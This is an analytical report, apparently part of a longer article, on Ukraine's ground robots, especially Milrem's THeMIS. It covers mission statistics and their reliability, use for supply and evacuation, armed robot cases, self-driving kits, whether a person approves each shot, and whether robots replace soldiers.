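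A week after the video, Milrem and Frontline showed a different anti-drone weapon at Eurosatory, a defence exhibition in Paris. It had four shotguns on a remote weapon station at the rear of a THeMIS, on a raised frame that left room for cargo underneath. A second mount at the front held a Mk 19. FPV drones threaten supply vehicles, and a Milrem representative told Barton that the weapon could help to protect them if the integration succeeded.

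There is demand for a ground robot that can counter drones. Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka, who commands the robotic systems of Ukraine's Da Vinci Wolves battalion, called such a robot a potential "game changer", according to Rozouvan's *DDAC 2026* (2026). Milrem and another company, Marduk, had developed a THeMIS that used AI to spot and track drones before the full-scale invasion, according to Altair's *Themis do zwalczania bsl* (2021). Five years later, Milrem was exhibiting a counter-drone weapon that it had not finished integrating.

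The shotgun mount was in testing as of June 2026 and was meant to detect, track and engage drones "with as much autonomy as possible", a Frontline representative told Barton. Frontline gave no details of the sensors or results, and did not say whether a person would approve each shot. A practical reason not to require approval is that an FPV drone flying at 100 km/h covers 50 metres, roughly the useful range of a shotgun, in less than two seconds. An operator several kilometres away, watching a video feed that may lag, would have little time to recognise the drone and press a button. The operator could approve the shot earlier, while the drone was much farther away, but the sensors would then have to pick out a small aircraft at that distance and distinguish it from the Ukrainian drones that often fly overhead.

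## Ground robots across the Ukrainian front and how autonomous they are

THeMIS is one model in Ukraine's much larger fleet of ground robots. The fleet completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, more than four times as many as in January, according to *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026). Most were simple supply runs, and people generally steer the robots remotely.

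### What the mission counts include

Ukraine's defence ministry takes its figures from DELTA, the military's battlefield-information software. According to Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026), units log their missions there, and specialists at Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster, verify them. Each verified mission earns the unit points it can exchange for drones, robots and other equipment.

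Monthly missions passed 9,000 in March 2026, up from about 2,900 the previous November, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026). The number of units using robots rose from 67 to 167 over the same period, so the average per unit rose only from about 43 missions a month to 54. Most of the growth up to March therefore came from more units joining the count. Some of them may already have been using robots and started logging missions because of the points. No later count of units seems to be public, so it's hard to say what drove the further rise to October. The ministry's monthly figures for January to October add up to about 171,000 missions.

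The points also give units a reason to exaggerate. The ministry has lowered its published totals only slightly, with August's falling from 25,143 to 25,136. The totals are evidently still checked after publication, but it is hard to tell from such small corrections how strict the checks are.

Farrell reports that units log each successful mission, so the count leaves out failures. One Ukrainian officer said robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five in some conditions, according to the Lowy Institute. That is probably an extreme case, but nobody outside the military can work out the usual failure rate without a count of attempts.

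The ministry first described the March missions as "combat and logistical" and later gave the same figure for logistics and evacuation. Combat is a tiny share under either description. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* put assault missions with gun turrets in the "dozens" by September 2026. This looks low, because NC13 alone had reported more than 60 assault and special operations, but even several hundred would be under 1% of the year's total.

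There seem to be no public national figures on how robot missions divide between supply and evacuation. The National Guard has delivered almost 6,200 tonnes of cargo and evacuated 499 people, including the dead, according to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія за допомогою дронів і НРК доставила 6,2 тисячі тонн вантажів* (2026). At 200 kg a trip, that cargo would take about 31,000 trips, or about 60 for every person evacuated. This ratio is only a rough guide because the figures combine ground robots with aerial drones. Evacuation matters more in some units. For example, a medical battalion earned the second-most points for robot missions in March.

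### How much THeMIS could contribute

If 15 THeMIS, the whole fleet until autumn 2025, had each run one mission a day in March 2026, they would have completed 465, or about 5% of the 9,072 missions that month. This is only an illustration, because no count of THeMIS missions is public.

One mission a day is probably an overestimate. The Lowy Institute cites a soldier whose unit sent one TerMIT, a smaller Ukrainian robot, on 18 trips in a month, each taking nearly five hours. At that rate, 15 THeMIS would have made 270 trips, or 3% of the total. But Milrem had delivered 70 vehicles by 5 March, according to Shephard Media, which at the same rate would account for about 14%. That would be a surprisingly large share for one foreign model. Kuzio (2026), in *Ukraine Becomes World Leader in Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, cites a mid-2025 estimate that Ukrainian companies make 99% of the country's ground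 robots.

Planned purchases would make the THeMIS fleet even smaller by comparison. In April 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the ministry would contract 25,000 ground robots in the first half of the year, according to Military Times' *Ukraine to field 25,000 ground robots in push to replace soldiers* (2026). Military Times called this more than double the 2025 total, but Ukraine's Arms Monitor (2026) gives 15,000 contracts for 2025, which would make the increase two-thirds. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy then set a target of at least 50,000 for all of 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *After Drones, Ukraine Orders 50,000 Ground Robots to Reshape the Battlefield* (2026). By September, contracts had reached nearly twice the previous year's level, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Десятки тисяч місій НРК* (2026), so the 25,000 target was probably within reach, while the 50,000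 target was still far off.

Contracted robots also take a long time to enter service at the front. Mykola Zinkevych, the commander of NC13, told Liuksikov (2025) in *The Winner is Not the One Who Invented the Technology* that a robot usually reaches a combat unit four to eight months after the manufacturer ships it to a warehouse. He said it may be out of date by then because the distances and loads that units need change every two months.

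### Why supply moved onto robots

Aerial drones made the roads too dangerous for ordinary vehicles. Soldiers of the 3rd Assault Brigade told Kyiv Post that Russian drones would spot any truck in the open, and artillery, mortars or an FPV drone would then hit it. Pilots control fibre-optic drones through a thin cable, so radio jamming can't stop them. These drones have extended the danger much further behind the front, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026). Kuzio puts the depth of the danger zone at 5 to 30 miles.

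A robot has to cross the same ground as a truck, but it is smaller and quieter, raises less dust, and has no driver to be killed if a drone hits it.

The 3rd Assault Brigade relies heavily on robots for front-line supply. Its robots carry up to 370 tonnes a month, according to a commander with the call sign Shorokh, who told Kyiv Post that his battalion had supplied the entire brigade's front line using only robots. A colonel cited by the Lowy Institute put the robots' share of the brigade's front-line logistics at 70%, which is more plausible. The brigade is among Ukraine's best financed, so other units have probably moved less of their supply onto robots. Fedorov's goal is for robots to handle all front-line logistics.

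Zelenskyy said in April that 22,000 robot missions in three months had spared 22,000 soldiers from the most dangerous work. The real number could be higher, because it would take ten soldiers carrying 20 kg each to deliver the 200 kg that one robot can carry. It could also be lower, because some trips would never have happened without a robot and the same soldier may have been spared many times.

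### Three combat cases and the word "autonomous"

Reports of robots in combat often fail to distinguish between remote control, autonomous navigation and autonomous engagement. Under remote control, a person steers the robot and fires its weapon over a radio, satellite or cable link. With autonomous navigation, the robot drives some or all of a route without a person steering. With autonomous engagement, the robot fires without a person making the decision. A robot can have self-driving functions and still need a person to fire, or track targets by itself while a person does all the driving.

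In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, in Kharkiv region, without infantry. Dozens of FPV drones struck from the air while ground robots, some carrying explosives and others machine guns, stormed the trench line, according to Forces News. People still controlled the machines. Ukraine claimed total success and scores of Russian casualties. Kuzio writes that Ukrainian officers used such attacks to study how well robots withstood jamming and operators coordinated with command centres.

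A machine-gun robot from the 3rd Assault Brigade held a position for 45 days in autumn 2025. Kyiv Post reports that it weighed 500–600 kg and had thermal and night-vision cameras, anti-jamming electronics and a Starlink receiver. Kuzio identifies it as a DevDroid TW 12.7 with a remotely operated gun. According to the Atlantic Council, the robot needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, or more than 20 times in all. The Atlantic Council does not say whether soldiers went to the robot or it drove back to them, so it is unclear how much danger the robot spared them. Shorokh confirmed the episode to Kyiv Post, but he belongs to the same brigade, and there seems to be no independent account of the fighting.

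In January 2026, three Russian soldiers surrendered to a Droid TW-7.62, another armed robot from the Ukrainian company DevDroid. The company released a video in which the soldiers approach one by one, take off their gear and lie down. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* called the robot "an autonomous combat machine". Litnarovych's *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers* called it "remotely operated".

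Litnarovych's description is better. The Euromaidan Press article says that the robot works "under remote supervision", and DevDroid itself said that the mission "was completed remotely". Both articles say that the robot has software that detects and tracks targets, which may be why one of them called it autonomous. A heading in the Euromaidan Press article says the robot has "autonomous target engagement", but the only functions the article lists are detecting, locking on to and tracking targets. Neither article claims that the robot drove itself. The video can't show how much the software did, because an operator-controlled robot would look much the same to the men surrendering.

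Ukraine launched a larger attack in autumn 2026, sending 28 armed robots, including some with grenade launchers and anti-tank weapons, against Russian positions near Lyman, according to Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reported that Russian drones defeated the attack. The figure of 28 comes from Russian sources, who may have inflated it, but the result fits a broader pattern of drones destroying ground robots in large numbers on both sides. Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally gives only 3,213 since 2022, so either at least one figure is wrong or they count different things, perhaps hits in one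 case and confirmed losses in the other.

### Milrem's self-driving kit

Milrem sells an add-on called MIFIK (Milrem Intelligent Function Integration Kit) that gives a THeMIS autonomous navigation. The operator can mark points on a route for the vehicle to drive to, tell it to follow a person or another vehicle, or send it back to base. The vehicle can also avoid obstacles and stay inside a set boundary, according to Novyny.LIVE. Milrem's Raul Rikk told Forces News that the vehicle retraces its route when sent back to base.

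The kit has worked in demonstrations. Shephard Media's *Milrem demonstrates autonomous capabilities* describes one in which a THeMIS followed another between two points and then turned back on command. It stopped when a person stepped into its path and drove on once the way was clear. Army Technology reports that the kit also performed well in trials by the Estonian Military Academy in July 2023. Neither report gives distances, speeds or how often a person had to take over. Stopping for obstacles is sensible on a training ground, but a robot that stopped for every branch on a road under drone surveillance would soon be destroyed.

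There seems to be no public evidence that anyone uses MIFIK in Ukraine. Mykyta Makushyn, the head of Milrem's Ukrainian office, praised it in his column for Novyny.LIVE as "literally saving minutes, and sometimes lives", but gave no Ukrainian example. Milrem's sponsored article in Calibre Defence doesn't mention the kit. It describes THeMIS in Ukraine as remotely operated and discusses autonomous driving only for HAVOC, a larger combat vehicle. Milrem is trying to sell autonomy and would have good reason to advertise its use in a war, so the kit is probably not in regular use there. Even so, some vehicles may have it, and a unit might have tried it without saying so.

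The lack of satellite positioning may be part of the problem, because a vehicle that drives between marked points has to know where it is. Kuzio writes that evacuation robots in Ukraine can't use GPS because Russia would jam it. Makushyn listed camera navigation without GPS among the gaps that companies could still fill.

### What favours self-driving and what holds it back

Jamming is the strongest reason to want autonomy, because a vehicle that can finish its route or drive home by itself may survive losing its link. Milrem has fitted THeMIS with Starlink and an electronic warfare package, but the Lowy Institute reports that even with satellite links, crews of Ukrainian robots still need backup radios, airborne relays and workarounds for lost signals. Shephard Media's *Ukraine's ground robot army still finding its feet* found that the communications systems were not fit for the robots'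 missions. Developers are also working on autonomous navigation for Ukrainian robots.

Autonomous functions could also let one or two operators control a group of vehicles, Milrem's Henrik Kotkas told Forces News. This would help armed units most because, according to Zinkevych, motivated people are hard to find and a machine-gunner needs extra training to fight through a remote turret. NC13's course for robot crews lasts a month and a half.

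Supply units can train people much faster. Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* describes a 54-year-old operator in the 33rd Mechanized Brigade who got his orders the day before he deployed and learned the job in several days. He said his unit was short of robots and batteries. A battery takes about four hours to charge, and the unit can lose half a day waiting for one, which self-driving would not change.

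The ground is a serious obstacle. The operator in Frontliner's report sees only what the front camera shows, and his robot moves at about walking pace and often gets stuck. The crew had to free one from the mud two metres at a time. Kyiv Post watched operators spin a robot's tracks to get it off something they couldn't identify on their screens. Software would have to recognise such hazards and escape them without help, probably using more sensors than a cheap robot carries.

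Those sensors cost money, and drones destroy many of the vehicles. Kyiv Post puts the base price of the 3rd Assault Brigade's robots at about $22,000. MIFIK's price doesn't seem to be public, but if such a kit added several thousand dollars to each robot, it would have to prevent a fair number of losses to pay for itself. The expense is easier to justify on a vehicle as large and presumably expensive as THeMIS.

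Commanders also have to trust the machines. In Ukrinform's *Platoon commander explains how Ukraine's 123rd Territorial Defense Brigade adapts ground drones*, the platoon commander compared the remaining scepticism about ground robots to early doubts about machine guns. He was talking about ground robots in general, and letting one drive itself with a wounded soldier on board would require much more confidence.

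### Who decides to fire

Kotkas told Forces News that "obviously the rules are you can't shoot autonomously", but didn't say whose rules he meant. They could be Milrem's policy, Estonian export conditions or the practice of Milrem's customers. The difference matters because Ukrainian companies and units fit their own weapons to the vehicles.

His colleague Rikk was less sure. He said that Russia and China had no such restrictions and that an enemy whose machines fired without human involvement would be faster than an army that approved every engagement. "Do we really want that?" he asked. His argument about speed is sound, particularly against drones, but he offered no evidence that Russia had fielded ground robots that choose their own targets.

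As far as anyone has disclosed, a person is involved in the decision to fire for the armed robots in these Ukrainian accounts. UNITED24 Media calls the turreted assault robots remotely operated, and the Lowy Institute says DevDroid's detection software helps operators notice people and movement at longer range. But nobody seems to have explained publicly who approves shots from the anti-drone weapons fitted to THeMIS.

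Once software can find a target and keep the gun on it, the operator's approval may be the only step left before autonomous engagement. Removing that step could take a small software change, which outsiders would find very hard to detect.

### Whether robots replace soldiers

The case for replacement is strongest on the routes to and from the front. Sofia Menichuk, who commands a casualty treatment point in the 3rd Assault Brigade, told Kyiv Post that robots evacuate about 80% of the brigade's wounded. She said a robot can often drive right up to a fighting position, while a pickup might stop dozens of metres short and leave soldiers to carry the casualty across open ground. "If we didn't have these UGVs, more soldiers would die," she said. An officer accompanied the reporter, and the unit checked the article for security leaks. But Menichuk was describing work she oversees, and she volunteered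 that robots get hit, stuck or broken.

Using ground robots still exposes some soldiers to danger. When one stalls, soldiers of the 33rd Brigade may have to walk several kilometres under the threat of drones to recover it, according to Frontliner. Abandoning a supply robot would be safer, but a unit that is already short of them has a strong reason to recover it.

Infantry are much harder to replace. The Atlantic Council argues that when small groups of Russian troops slip into a town, Ukraine needs soldiers to clear the buildings and hold them. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has said that robots already reduce casualties but can't yet replace people at scale. The best evidence that robots can replace infantry is the 45-day case, which shows that a robot can cover a piece of ground with fire for weeks, though it couldn't have searched a cellar or repaired its own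 position.

In summer 2025, NC13 used robots to attack Russian positions in Kharkiv region. Zelenskyy called the operation the first capture of an enemy position using only unmanned platforms. Zinkevych told Liuksikov that his robots were supposed to destroy the Russian shelters before an infantry attack, but the Russians surrendered. Ukrainian infantry then took up the positions within 15 minutes, without firing a shot. The robots carried out the assault, which would have been the most dangerous part for the soldiers, but soldiers still had to occupy the ground.

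Robots have not made armoured ambulances unnecessary. Mukhina (2026), in *Robots won't replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both*, reports an 80% shortage of armoured vehicles for medical evacuation. The company sells both, so its view that robots won't replace armoured vehicles is less self-serving than it might look. An evacuation by robot typically takes around three hours, according to Kyiv Post, and a medic in an armoured ambulance could treat the patient on the way. But it is difficult to get such a large vehicle close enough to the front without a drone hitting it, so it makes sense to use a robot for the first stretch and an ambulance for the rest.

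Milrem's Calibre Defence article says that its vehicles "are not substitutes for troops", and company executive Patrick Shepherd made the same point in Aviation & Defence Universe's *UGVs Are Here to Enhance Soldiers, Not Replace Them*. This position suits a company selling to armies, but it also fits the Ukrainian evidence.

Some Ukrainian commanders expect robots to do more. Zinkevych thinks they could take over up to 80% of an infantryman's tasks, though he adds that they don't replace people, who still have to operate, maintain and improve them. Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the 3rd Army Corps, went further. According to the Lowy Institute, he argued that units using robots actively could need up to 30% fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80% fewer. The first forecast is nearly due, but there seems to be no public figure for how many fewer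 infantry his own corps now needs.
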